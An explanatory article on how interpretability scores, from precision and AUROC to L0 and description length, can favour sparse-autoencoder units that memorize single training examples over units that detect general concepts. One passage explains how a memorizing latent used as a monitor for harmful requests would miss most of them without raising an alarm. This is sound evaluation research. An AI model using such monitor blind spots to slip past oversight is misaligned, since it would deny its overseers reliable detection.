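# Interpretability metrics that reward memorizing individual training examples instead of concepts

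## What it means for a unit to encode an example instead of a concept

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. A network turns each input, such as a sentence or an image, into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them layer by layer. Researchers break these lists into smaller pieces and look for a human meaning in each piece. Because a large model can yield millions of pieces, they use automatic scores to judge how well each meaning fits. Some of these scores are flawed because they rate highest a piece that responds to one memorized training example, one particular word or an accident of the dataset, and rate lower a piece that responds, with a few mistakes, to the general idea the researchers had in mind.

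A *unit* is any piece of a model's activations that someone interprets and scores. It fires, or is active, on an input when its value rises above zero or some other threshold. The most obvious unit is a single neuron, which is one number in the list of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. This led researchers to try other ways of dividing up the activations.

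### Where units come from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are numbers in the activation list, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for these dictionaries, give the basic form. From an activation x the encoder computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the decoder computes a reconstruction x̂ = Vh + c. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize

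‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalizes activity in h, so most entries of h are zero for any given input. Each entry is a unit, called a *latent*. Neither term measures whether a latent is meaningful, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Researchers instead train on reconstruction and sparsity as proxies and hope that the resulting latents are meaningful. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, therefore call a latent "a candidate unit of analysis rather than a guaranteed semantic concept".

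With a *probe*, the researcher chooses the meaning first. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method. The researcher runs texts through a trained network, such as a sentiment classifier, records the activations at some layer, and trains a small second classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from those activations alone. The unit is the probe's output. When the probe predicts well, people tend to conclude that the network has learned something about the property. Belinkov relays a warning that the probe may have memorized its own training set, in which case its accuracy is little evidence of what the network has learned.

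Automated labelling gives names to units that have none. The research group EleutherAI described one such pipeline in a July 2024 post. The pipeline collects snippets of text that activate a latent, marks the words where it fires, and asks a language model to describe the pattern. In one sample the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so the obvious label is "idioms". A language model then tests the label by using it to predict where the latent is active. People tend to then treat the latent and its label as the same thing, which is risky. *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, a forum post about improving on EleutherAI's tool, reports a hand check of 50 latents from one SAE in which 38% of the labels failed, some because they were too broad or too narrow and others because they were false.

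Concept-based explanations start from concepts that people have named. A concept activation vector is a direction in activation space that separates examples of a chosen concept, such as stripes, from other inputs. A concept bottleneck model must make its decision through a layer whose entries stand for concepts its designers fixed in advance. Prototype classifiers, a related design for images, compare a new image with patches of training images. In these classifiers, the unit is the prototype.

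### Concepts, and what passes for them

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognize across different instances or contexts. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns, defines it more briefly as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have. Read literally, the shorter definition would include "is the 4,117th sentence of the training set", which the first definition excludes by requiring a concept to be reusable. Here, a *concept* is a property that many different inputs share, including inputs new to the network. If new inputs didn't count, a unit could match a concept perfectly by storing a finite list of inputs.

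Units fall short of this in three degrees, and they call for different tests.

In the most extreme case, a unit encodes a single instance. Such a *memorizing unit* responds to one training example or its near copies but does not respond to new examples of the same kind. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* describes toy models trained on limited datasets. The models that overfitted stored data points in superposition, meaning that they packed more items into their activations than the activations have dimensions, while the models that generalized stored features in the same way. Whether a model overfitted or generalized depended on the size of the dataset. Because these models are very small, the result shows that networks can store individual examples this way, but not how often large ones do.

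In a milder failure, the unit encodes a surface form, responding to many inputs that share wording, often a single token (a word or word fragment, the smallest piece of text a language model handles). Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on "bank" in both the financial and the riverside sense. As the dictionary grows, it may split into one latent for "investment bank" and one for "river bank", or into detectors that fire on "bank" whatever the context. EleutherAI tested for such context-independent latents in the language model GPT-2. The group picked out latents whose stronger activations involved at most twenty different tokens, then built nonsense sentences out of 19 random tokens plus one that normally activates the latent. A latent that still fires on these sentences depends little on context. In a random sample of 1,000 latents from the odd-numbered layers, a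 substantial portion of those in the earlier layers behaved this way.

Another test is to change a text's wording while keeping its meaning. Huang and colleagues did this with paraphrases, again on GPT-2. In their widest dictionary, latents active between 0.5% and 5% of the time stayed active on a paraphrase with an average probability of 0.585, compared with 0.956 for latents active at least half the time. Part of that gap is expected, because a latent that is nearly always on will usually be on for the paraphrase too. But 0.585 is still low for latents labeled with a meaning inferred from their strongest examples. Huang and colleagues fairly note that some rare latents may track wording, and these should turn off when the wording changes. In that case, the mistake is labeling them by meaning.

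The subtlest failure is encoding a *dataset quirk*, a regularity that holds only within one dataset. A unit that follows a quirk still generalizes to new inputs from the same source. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that an image latent may line up with human annotations because of background cues, or because two attributes tend to occur together, without encoding the attribute itself. To test for this, they make pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped, and check whether the latents matched to that attribute switch on or off accordingly, which a latent that tracks only the background would not do.

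### Precision and recall

Two ratios define the problem exactly. *Precision* is the share of a unit's activating inputs that contain the concept. *Recall* is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. Both have the same numerator, the number of inputs that contain the concept and activate the unit.

In a set of 10,000 inputs, 100 contain the concept. Unit A fires on 80 of those and on 20 inputs that don't contain the concept. Unit B fires on one of the 100 and on nothing else.

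| | Fires, concept present | Fires, concept absent | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80/100 = 0.8 | 80/100 = 0.8 |
| Unit B | 1 | 0 | 99 | 1/1 = 1.0 | 1/100 = 0.01 |

Nearly everyone would call A the better detector. But a score computed only from the inputs that activate a unit is higher for B, because one in five of the inputs that activate A is wrong, while the only input that activates B is right. The score leaves out B's 99 misses because those inputs don't activate B.

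Low recall does not prove that a unit memorizes. B might encode a narrower concept that appears only once in this sample. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) discusses a unit that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", and an automated metric that rated the label "stop" highly. In a hypothetical corpus where 50 of the 1,000 occurrences of "stop" follow "don't" or "can't", the unit would have precision 1.0 and recall 0.05 as a detector of "stop", much like B. But unlike a memorizing unit, it will also fire on "don't stop" in a new sentence. Telling the two apart therefore requires new inputs that resemble the ones the unit already fires on.

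A latent can also miss instances of its concept for reasons other than memorization or narrowness. In feature absorption, a latent for words starting with S may fail to fire on "short" because another latent, specific to "short", fires in its place. Karvonen and colleagues describe such a latent, which might fire on 95% of S-words and miss an arbitrary 5%. Its recall of 0.95 looks excellent, and it does generalize, but someone reading its activating examples could not guess which words it misses.

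Dataset quirks cause the opposite problem. If every striped bird in a collection stood on snow, and no other bird did, a unit that detects snow would have precision and recall of 1.0 for stripes. Revealing the confusion requires inputs from outside that collection, or edited pairs like those of Klotz and colleagues.

The literature uses "precision" and "recall" in two opposite ways. EleutherAI and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* apply them to the label, as a predictor of when the unit activates. In the example above, the label "stop" covers every input that activates the unit, so its recall is 1.0, but only 50 of the 1,000 inputs it covers activate the unit, so its precision is 0.05. Measuring the unit as a predictor of the label swaps these values, giving a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.05. When *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* criticizes labels for having good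 recall and poor precision, this page would therefore say that the unit has good precision and poor recall.

### Why the misses stay out of sight

Activating examples are easy to collect. Researchers run a large body of text through the network, record where each unit fires and keep the strongest cases. Labelling has also become affordable. EleutherAI put the cost for 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

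Identifying the inputs on which a unit should have fired requires knowing which concept it encodes. For a unit found without supervision, the concept is only a guess made from the activating examples. The unit's recall is the share of inputs matching its label on which it fires, which is the same quantity as the label's precision. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls this precision "extremely expensive" to evaluate with the method then in use, which had GPT-4 simulate the unit's activity from its label. The paper adds that low precision becomes a worse problem as dictionaries grow and their latents become sparser and more specific.

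Adding random inputs to the test helps only a little. The label test in *SAEBench* mixes sequences that activate the latent with random control sequences, and EleutherAI used twenty random non-activating examples per latent in a similar test. Unit B does not activate on 9,999 inputs, 99 of which contain the concept. If B is tested with twenty random draws from these inputs, the draws include 0.2 concept-bearing inputs on average, and about 82% of the time they include none. In those cases, if the label names the full concept, a judge who marks inputs as active exactly when they contain the concept gets a perfect result. EleutherAI describes random counterexamples as a weak signal.

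Human annotations, where they exist, remove the difficulty. Klotz and colleagues use images that people have annotated attribute by attribute, so they can compare the images on which a latent fires with the complete list of images that have, say, a striped belly, and count the misses. But they can only test attributes on the annotators' list, and SAEs were supposed to be useful for finding things nobody had listed.

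Some would question whether a unit needs high recall at all. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, separates several standards that researchers conflate when they say a unit has a single meaning. For example, a unit can fire on a coherent set of inputs without reliably detecting a concept, or the reverse. The paper argues that neither standard defines single meaning, and that a unit has a single meaning when it maps onto one causally relevant variable in the network's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation. This seems to imply that a memorizing unit can have a single meaning, provided the network uses it in its computation. For someone mapping that computation, "this latent stores one sentence" may be a true and useful finding, as long as the latent is labeled that way.

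A unit that encodes an example instead of a concept makes a poor monitor. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use the example of a latent whose activating texts are all harmful requests. Those texts don't show which harmful requests the latent misses. A latent that fires on all harmful requests can reveal how the model handles harmful input in general, but one that fires on a few stored phrasings reveals only how the model handles those phrasings. Used as a monitor, a latent with unit B's numbers would miss 99 of every 100 harmful requests. It would also never raise a false alarm, so the people running it would see no errors in the log and have no reason to look further.

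Monitors have had a similar problem in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data. The comparison doesn't show whether stored phrasings caused the gap, since information lost in the SAE's reconstruction would also produce one. But a probe for harmful intent learns from prompts already labeled harmful, including ones a latent would miss, while an SAE trains without labels.

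## Testing scoring formulas by removing and adding labels

Unit B outscores unit A when a score ignores the misses, so the obvious remedy is a formula that counts them. Many such formulas exist, and papers often choose one without giving a reason. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) writes 18 scores, most of them from earlier studies, in one notation and applies two simple tests to each. Five scores passed, eleven failed and two were borderline.

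### Two lists of numbers

In this notation, every score is a function of two lists, a and c. For a dataset of n inputs, a holds the unit's activation on each input, and c holds the probability that the concept is present in that input. The entries of c can come from human raters, an annotated dataset or another model.

In a common kind of human study, raters look at a unit's most strongly activating inputs and judge whether the label fits. Written this way, such a study measures precision and nothing else. (The paper uses the opposite naming and calls this quantity "recall".)

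Several of the formulas need yes-or-no lists, so researchers pick a threshold above which a unit counts as firing. Let TP be the number of inputs where the unit fires and the concept is present, FP the number where it fires without the concept, and FN the number of misses. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the size of the overlap between the two sets of inputs by the size of their union. Since F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), F1 and IoU always rank units in the same order.

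AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has two versions. If the concept labels are the ground truth, it is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random input without it, with ties counting half. The paper calls this version "inverse AUC". If the unit's firing is the ground truth, it is the probability that a random activating input has a higher concept label than a random non-activating one, which the paper calls AUC. The difference between the two versions matters a great deal for unit B.

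AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The paper's main version ranks inputs from the highest concept label to the lowest. At each step down the ranking, it takes the share of inputs so far that activate the unit and weights it by the fraction of the unit's activating inputs added at that step.

The last two formulas work on graded activations. Cosine similarity is a·c / (‖a‖‖c‖), and Pearson correlation is the same formula applied after subtracting each list's mean from its entries.

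### The two tests

Both tests start from a unit whose correct concept is known and from its score against the true labels.

The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half. The remaining labels describe too narrow a concept, like "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats. The extra-labels test keeps the true labels and adds false ones to random inputs until there are about twice as many positive labels. The concept is then too broad, like "animals" for a unit that fires only on dogs. Both changes make the description worse, so the score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues put all the formulas on a common scale, count a score as falling if it drops by more than 0.001, and pass a formula if its score falls for over 90% of units in both tests.

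Suppose a perfect detector fires on exactly the 100 inputs, out of 10,000, that contain its concept. After the erasure, about 50 labels remain, so half of the activating inputs count as false positives. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5, while recall stays at 1. After the doubling, precision stays at 1 because every activating input still has its label, but recall falls to 0.5 because the detector fires on only half of the labeled inputs. In both tests, F1 falls to 0.67 and IoU to 0.5.

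Unit B, labeled with the full concept, is an extreme example of the extra-labels case because the label covers 100 inputs and the unit fires on only one of them.

The experiments covered eight groups of units. Six came from image models:

- 1,400 output units of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs
- 2,048 hidden neurons of ResNet-50, an older network trained on the same collection
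- the output neurons of a smaller network trained on photographs of places
- the hidden neurons of that same network
- the 112 concept neurons of a bottleneck model for birds
- 112 linear probes for the same bird attributes

The other two groups were output neurons of two sizes of GPT-2, for the 500 most common tokens. Output neurons are convenient because the correct concept is the class or token that the neuron predicts. For hidden neurons the correct concept is unknown, so the researchers used whichever class or broader category had the highest IoU. IoU's perfect result on the ResNet-50 neurons is less impressive because IoU was also used to choose their labels.

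The table first shows the share of units whose score fell, averaged over the eight groups. It then shows the scores of units A and B against the full concept, calculated from their counts.

| Formula | Fell, labels erased | Fell, labels added | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.996 | 0.990 |
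| AUROC, unit as truth | 95% | 59% | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| AUROC, concept as truth | 53% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.505 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Cosine | 99% | 99% | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Precision and AUROC with the unit as truth both rank B above A, and both failed the extra-labels test. AUROC with the concept as truth gives B 0.505, hardly better than chance, so it could be used to catch memorizing units. But it failed the other test because it barely changes when a label is too narrow. Recall fell for 46% of units after the erasure because random erasure leaves recall unchanged on average, lowering it about as often as raising it.

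The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have both scored labels for units in language models with a method that failed the test of adding labels. To save money, they computed a correlation on a sample in which half the inputs were those that activated the unit most strongly and half were random. Ordinary correlation passed both tests, but with this sampling the score fell for only 60% of units when labels were added. The paper's version used 25 strong inputs and 25 random ones. If a concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs, doubling its labels puts a false label among the 25 random inputs only about once in 40 samples, so the score usually doesn't change. This fits an earlier result from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, in which Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked whether neurons in GPT-2 XL fire on all and only the texts that match their GPT-4-written labels. They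 found high error rates even for the most confident labels.

### Rare concepts

Most of the failures happen because the concepts are rare. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of concepts that occur in as many as half of all inputs or as few as one in 10,000. For a concept with frequency γ, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by γ, which is 0.1 for a concept in a tenth of inputs but only 0.001 for one in a thousand. AUROC computed with the unit as ground truth falls by 0.084 in the first case and 0.0008 in the second. F1 falls by a third and IoU by half at every frequency.

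Accuracy and AUROC give credit for inputs where the unit doesn't fire and the concept is absent. When a concept is rare, nearly all inputs are like that, so they largely determine the score. F1 and IoU leave those inputs out. More formulas passed on the bird data, where each attribute appears in at least 5% of images, than on ImageNet, where a typical class appears in 0.1%. Training pushes SAE latents to fire rarely, so they fall in the rare range, where the weak formulas fail.

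Rare firing also makes scores unreliable as estimates. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a score on one dataset as an estimate of the score on all inputs of that kind, and bound the error. With probability 1 − δ, measured accuracy lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of its true value. For precision, n becomes the number of inputs that activate the unit, and for recall the number that contain the concept. With δ = 0.05, unit A's precision of 0.8 is good to within 0.14. Unit B's precision rests on a single input and its bound is 1.36, which is wider than the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. The recall of both units is good to within 0.14, easily enough to tell 0.80 from 0.01.

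Yan and colleagues also propose redrawing the dataset at random, with replacement, and labeling the unit again each time to see whether the label stays the same. Unit B should do badly on this test because about 37% of the redrawn datasets would not contain its one activating input, so the labeling method would have nothing to base a label on.

### The price of counting misses

Human studies have mostly used precision because it is cheap to measure. Raters only need to see the inputs that activate the unit, whereas the other formulas need labels for the whole dataset. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that labeling 50,000 images for one unit and one label costs about $600. They cut this to $2.16 by showing raters mostly the images likely to affect the correlation, then correcting for the uneven sampling and for raters' mistakes. The resulting estimate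 of the correlation has an expected error of around 20%.

They used this to score five labeling methods on 200 hidden neurons from two image models. The best method averaged a correlation of about 0.21, and the others averaged between 0.10 and 0.15. Two methods in which a language model writes the label did no better than simpler ones, partly because they concentrate on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and produce labels that are too specific.

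Some of this may be noise in the ratings. Raters were wrong about 23% of the time. With one rater per image and no correction, even a perfect detector of a concept found in 50 of 50,000 images would get a correlation of only about 0.04, because about 11,500 images would have false labels. The study's correction combines three ratings per image with an estimate from SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, but the winning method also used SigLIP to choose its labels. When *Beyond Top Activations* replaced the SigLIP estimate with a flat one, the winner's correlation for the vision transformer dropped from 0.25 to 0.10, and its lead over the runner-up was no longer statistically significant. The winner still ranked first, but its original margin seems to be partly due to this shared use of SigLIP.

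### What a pass is worth

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as a minimum for any score, so passing them doesn't make a score good. A formula can also pass on average but do badly in some settings. On the output neurons of the places network, removing labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of units. One possible cause is units that fire on far fewer inputs than their concept covers. Unit B, for example, fires on only one input. Removing half of its concept's labels raises its F1 from 0.02 to 0.04 if that input keeps its label, and lowers it to zero otherwise.

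Formulas that pass this test can still have other faults. A second experiment checked whether each formula scores correct pairings of unit and concept above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Adding 1 to every activation of the bird model's concept neurons lowered cosine similarity's result from 0.90 to 0.04 but did not change the other formulas' results. The addition changes nothing important about the neurons, since the next layer can absorb the constant. Over all the groups in that experiment, correlation did best, at 0.88, compared with 0.67 for precision.

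The paper also tries combining formulas. The harmonic mean of the two versions of AUROC passes both tests in simulation, but a score only has to fall by 0.001 to pass. This combined formula would give unit B 0.67, not very far below unit A's 0.90.

The paper lists further limits. The second experiment relies mostly on output neurons, which may differ from hidden ones. The framework also covers only which inputs activate a unit. It leaves out the unit's effect on the network's output, which the researchers consider equally important.

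### A label as narrow as its unit

These formulas all compare a unit with a label, but none of them measures whether the label is a concept. Suppose someone labels unit B by looking at its one activating input and writes "this exact sentence". The list c then has a single 1, in the same place as the single 1 in a, so there are no false alarms or misses. Precision, recall, F1, IoU, both versions of AUROC, AUPRC, correlation and cosine all equal 1.0. Unit A, which has a concept for a label but makes forty mistakes, scores lower on every one. A better formula can't fix this, because any measure of agreement has to be highest when the two lists are identical.

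The label doesn't have to be so literal. A language model might write "a lighthouse keeper talking to his cat". If no other sentence in the dataset fits that description, the two lists are still identical.

The tests with missing and extra labels don't help here either. The simulated detectors match their concepts exactly, and the rarest fire on one input in 10,000, so Unit B with its own sentence as the label looks just like one of them.

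That result is valid by the paper's own standard. Oikarinen and colleagues want an explanation to describe which inputs activate a unit strongly, and they count any text description as a concept, so "this exact sentence" describes unit B perfectly. But the score is not evidence that the unit encodes something reusable. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) make the related complaint that when a score depends on a written label, it is hard to separate the quality of the label from the interpretability of the latent.

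Oikarinen and colleagues advise evaluating a label on different data from the data used to write it. This can help if the label is a little broader than the unit, because the new data may contain other lighthouse keepers, and unit B will not fire on them. But if nothing in the new data fits the label, B never fires and its F1 is 0/0, which does not count against it. If the new data include a near copy of the stored sentence, B gets a perfect score again.

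A more dependable approach is to make new inputs that fit the label, as sensitivity tests do for text. For images, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) generates pictures from a neuron's label and measures how well the neuron's activation separates them from random pictures. A neuron that had stored one photograph would score about 0.5 (chance) unless the generator reproduced that photograph. One problem with this method is that some of the random pictures may also contain the concept, but the evaluation counts them as negatives. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore suggest measuring recall on generated inputs and precision on real ones, then combining the two into F1.

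The other solution is to choose the concept before looking at the unit. Klotz and colleagues do this by taking each attribute in their human annotations and looking for the SAE latent with the highest F1. A latent like unit B gets an F1 of 0.02, however its activating image is described.

Searching for the best latent brings back some of the problem, though, because a larger dictionary offers more candidates and the best of them will match better by luck alone. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets from the same search. Because SAEs often split one concept across several latents, they also reasonably let a group of latents represent one attribute. They add latents one at a time as long as F1 improves, and count the attribute as detected when any latent in the group fires. But a hundred latents like unit B, each storing a different one of the hundred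 relevant images, would together reach an F1 of 1.0. Ten of them would reach only 0.18, so keeping the group small limits how much memorization can raise the score.

Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but the matched latents tended to respond less reliably when an edited image gained or lost the attribute. Latents tied to particular images would produce that pattern, but so would latents that respond to a background cue, and the F1 scores don't distinguish between them.

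## Sparsity scores and dictionaries that store whole examples

The formulas in the previous section score a unit against a label. Developers of SAEs more often compare whole dictionaries, using two metrics computed without labels. These are reconstruction error, which SAE training also penalizes, and L0, the average number of latents active on an input. A dictionary is considered better if it has lower error at the same L0, or lower L0 at the same error. Developers use L0 as a proxy for meaning, on the idea that an explanation with fewer parts is easier to read. But a dictionary can get the best possible value on both metrics without learning any concepts.

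### One entry for every data point

Take a set of training activations, each scaled to length 1, and build a dictionary with one latent per activation. Latent i has the direction xᵢ, and its encoder computes

hᵢ = ReLU( (xᵢ·x − b) / (1 − b) ).

The product xᵢ·x is 1 when x is xᵢ and smaller for every other activation. If b is below 1 but larger than the product of any two different training activations, latent i is 1 on its own example and 0 on all the others. Each training activation is then reconstructed by exactly one latent with no error, so L0 is 1 and the reconstruction error is 0.

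The standard training penalty also favors storing whole examples. It penalizes the sum of the latents' values, and developers usually fix the length of every direction at 1 so that rescaling can't lower the penalty. By the triangle inequality, the values needed to build an activation of length 1 from these directions sum to at least 1. A single direction pointing at the activation reaches that minimum, while two perpendicular directions used equally, say "blue" and "square", need a sum of √2, or about 1.41. Storing the training set therefore minimizes the training loss if the dictionary is big enough.

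Real dictionaries are much too small to give every training example its own latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on 300 million tokens of GPT-2 activations for *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. The widest has 98,304 latents, or about one for every 3,000 tokens. But comparing dictionaries by L0 and reconstruction error still favors wider ones. Between 12,288 and 98,304 latents, L0 stayed at 43.9 while the error fell from 1.46 to 1.14. Neither metric distinguishes latents for new concepts from latents for narrower versions of old ones.

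Leask and colleagues added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Latents unlike anything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce its error, so they carried information it lacked. Latents that closely resembled existing ones tended to increase the error, because the dictionary now represented the same thing twice. When the researchers replaced the existing latents with these similar ones instead, L0 fell on average. Some of the similar latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. A second SAE, trained on the directions of a large dictionary, broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and words starting with a capital E. Einstein is still a concept, since many different texts mention him, but his latent is closer to a particular case than its parts are.

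### Counting the bits in an explanation

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose judging dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the data under a given code. Suppose someone wants to send a network's activations to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the sender transmits which of the D latents it is, which takes log₂ D bits, and how active it is, which takes B bits. The description length per input is then at most about

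L0 (B + log₂ D).

Widening a dictionary usually lowers L0 but raises log₂ D, so under this measure a dictionary can be too sparse. The paper illustrates the bound with three ways of sending GPT-2's activations at 7 bits per value.

| What is sent | L0 | D | Bits per token, as printed | Bits per token, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents of an ordinary SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
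| All 768 raw activations | – | – | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One latent per possible sequence | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The last row contains an arithmetic mistake. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the sequences are 128 tokens long, so log₂ D is 1,999. The printed figure is 7 × 1,999, but the bound adds the two terms, which gives 2,006. With this correction, the ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, but the memorizing dictionary's description is only 1.4 times as long, not ten times, and is shorter than that of the raw activations. The paper also notes that the comparison is a little unfair, because the SAE loses 7% of the variance in the activations and the other two methods lose nothing.

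Ayonrinde and colleagues then tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images. They trained SAEs with different widths and sparsity levels, chose settings that gave the same mean squared error on test images (0.0150), and estimated each one's description length with values rounded to about 5 bits. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned diffuse patterns or small fragments that could belong to many digits. Wide dictionaries with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits that looked like images from the dataset, and choosing by L0 alone would have selected one of these. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents were longer strokes that several digits share.

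This evidence is mostly visual. The paper shows a random sample of latents from each dictionary and doesn't measure how closely they match particular training images. The near-copies seem closer to templates, such as a 7 with a certain slant, which are less reusable than strokes but still apply to more than one image. They are probably not memorizing units in the strict sense, because the wide dictionaries must have latents that fire on new digits to reach the same error on test images as the others.

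### What rules out the stored examples

The bound alone doesn't rule out memorization. A dictionary made of MNIST's 60,000 training images would have an L0 of 1 on those images and take 5 + log₂ 60,000, or about 21 bits per image (23 bits at the 7 bits per value used for GPT-2). Strokes are unlikely to take fewer bits, since even two active latents from a dictionary of 100 would take 23 bits at 5 bits per value. For GPT-2, a dictionary with one latent for each of 300 million training tokens would take 7 + 28 = 35 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the ordinary SAE. The paper's figure for memorization is high only because the paper counts every possible sequence, while a memorizing dictionary needs entries only for its training data.

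Two other parts of the method have to exclude dictionaries that store whole examples. One is error on held-out data. A dictionary of stored digits would have to approximate each new digit with a single training image, and would probably miss the error target of 0.0150. Ayonrinde and colleagues advise using test error for small datasets, so their MNIST experiment has this protection.

The other is the length of the dictionary, which a full description must include because the receiver needs it to decode anything. The paper leaves this length out because it stays fixed while the number of bits spent on the latents grows with the data. That holds for a dictionary of fixed width, but a dictionary with one entry per example grows as fast as the data. Each stored GPT-2 activation takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits, so memorizing takes 5,376 + 35 = 5,411 bits per token in total, slightly more than sending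 the raw activations. The ordinary SAE's 25,000 entries, spread over 300 million tokens, add less than half a bit per token. With the dictionary included, memorizing takes almost four times as many bits as the ordinary SAE.

### Latents for combinations

L0 also rewards smaller steps toward memorization, such as *feature splitting*, in which a wider dictionary divides a latent into narrower ones, as in the earlier "bank" example. Some splits are informative. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Ayonrinde and colleagues give dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts as an example of undesirable splitting.

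Their toy case shows why L0 can't tell the two apart. Suppose inputs can have property A, property B, both or neither. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B, and both fire when both properties are present. Another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and "A and B", and never uses more than one at a time. Both reconstruct every input perfectly. If p_A, p_B and p_AB are the probabilities of A, of B and of both together, then

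L0 with two latents = p_A + p_B

L0 with three latents = p_A + p_B − p_AB.

The third latent lowers L0 if A and B ever occur together, even by coincidence. It lowers description length in fewer cases. For latents that are either on or off, description length is the sum over latents of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), where p is the fraction of inputs on which a latent fires. The results below assume that A and B each occur in 10% of inputs.

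| | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (together in 1% of inputs) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| A and B usually together (8% of inputs) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The third latent starts to save bits when A and B occur together in about one input in 40. This seems reasonable for a pair like "San" and "Francisco". But the split lowers recall. In the second row, the latent for A alone fires on only a fifth of the inputs that contain A, and the split still gives a shorter description length.

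Description length can also favor latents that combine unrelated features. Leask and colleagues describe objects with one of three colors and one of three shapes. A dictionary can use six latents, one for each color and shape, with an L0 of 2, or nine latents such as "blue square", with an L0 of 1. Neither paper calculates the description lengths, but if all nine combinations are equally common, the formula gives 5.51 bits for the six latents and 4.53 for the nine. The formula codes each latent separately, so it uses extra bits by ignoring that an object has only one color and one shape. A code that sent the color as one choice out of three, and then the shape in the same way, would need 3.17 bits, the same as one choice out of nine. The six-latent dictionary would then have the shorter total description, because the dictionary itself takes fewer bits to describe.

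Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest something similar for nested categories. A conventional SAE keeps L0 low by learning one latent for birds and another for all other animals, so the second misses every bird. Feature absorption, mentioned earlier, leaves similar gaps. The hierarchical dictionary they propose lets the bird latent fire only when the animal latent does, which raises L0 but always shortens the description.

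### Sparsity as a stand-in for meaning

These arguments concern extremes and toy cases. Recent evidence suggests that L0 tracks meaning poorly in the dictionaries people actually train.

The largest comparison, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), tested more than 600 SAEs. It used automated labelling and a new test to measure whether a latent has one coherent meaning. A language model received only the latent's label and three new inputs, on which the latent was weakly, moderately and strongly active, and had to rank the inputs by how active the latent was. The score is the share of trials with the order exactly right, and guessing would give one in six.

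Zhang and Wang compared this score with a composite of three easily computed metrics that developers watch during training: L0, reconstruction error and the share of latents that almost never fire. The rank correlation was 0.71 for the quarter of each dictionary's latents that contribute most to the total activation on an average input, but only 0.36 for all latents together. Even with the higher correlation, the composite was little help in choosing the best configurations, because its top ten and the top ten by coherence had only one or two in common.

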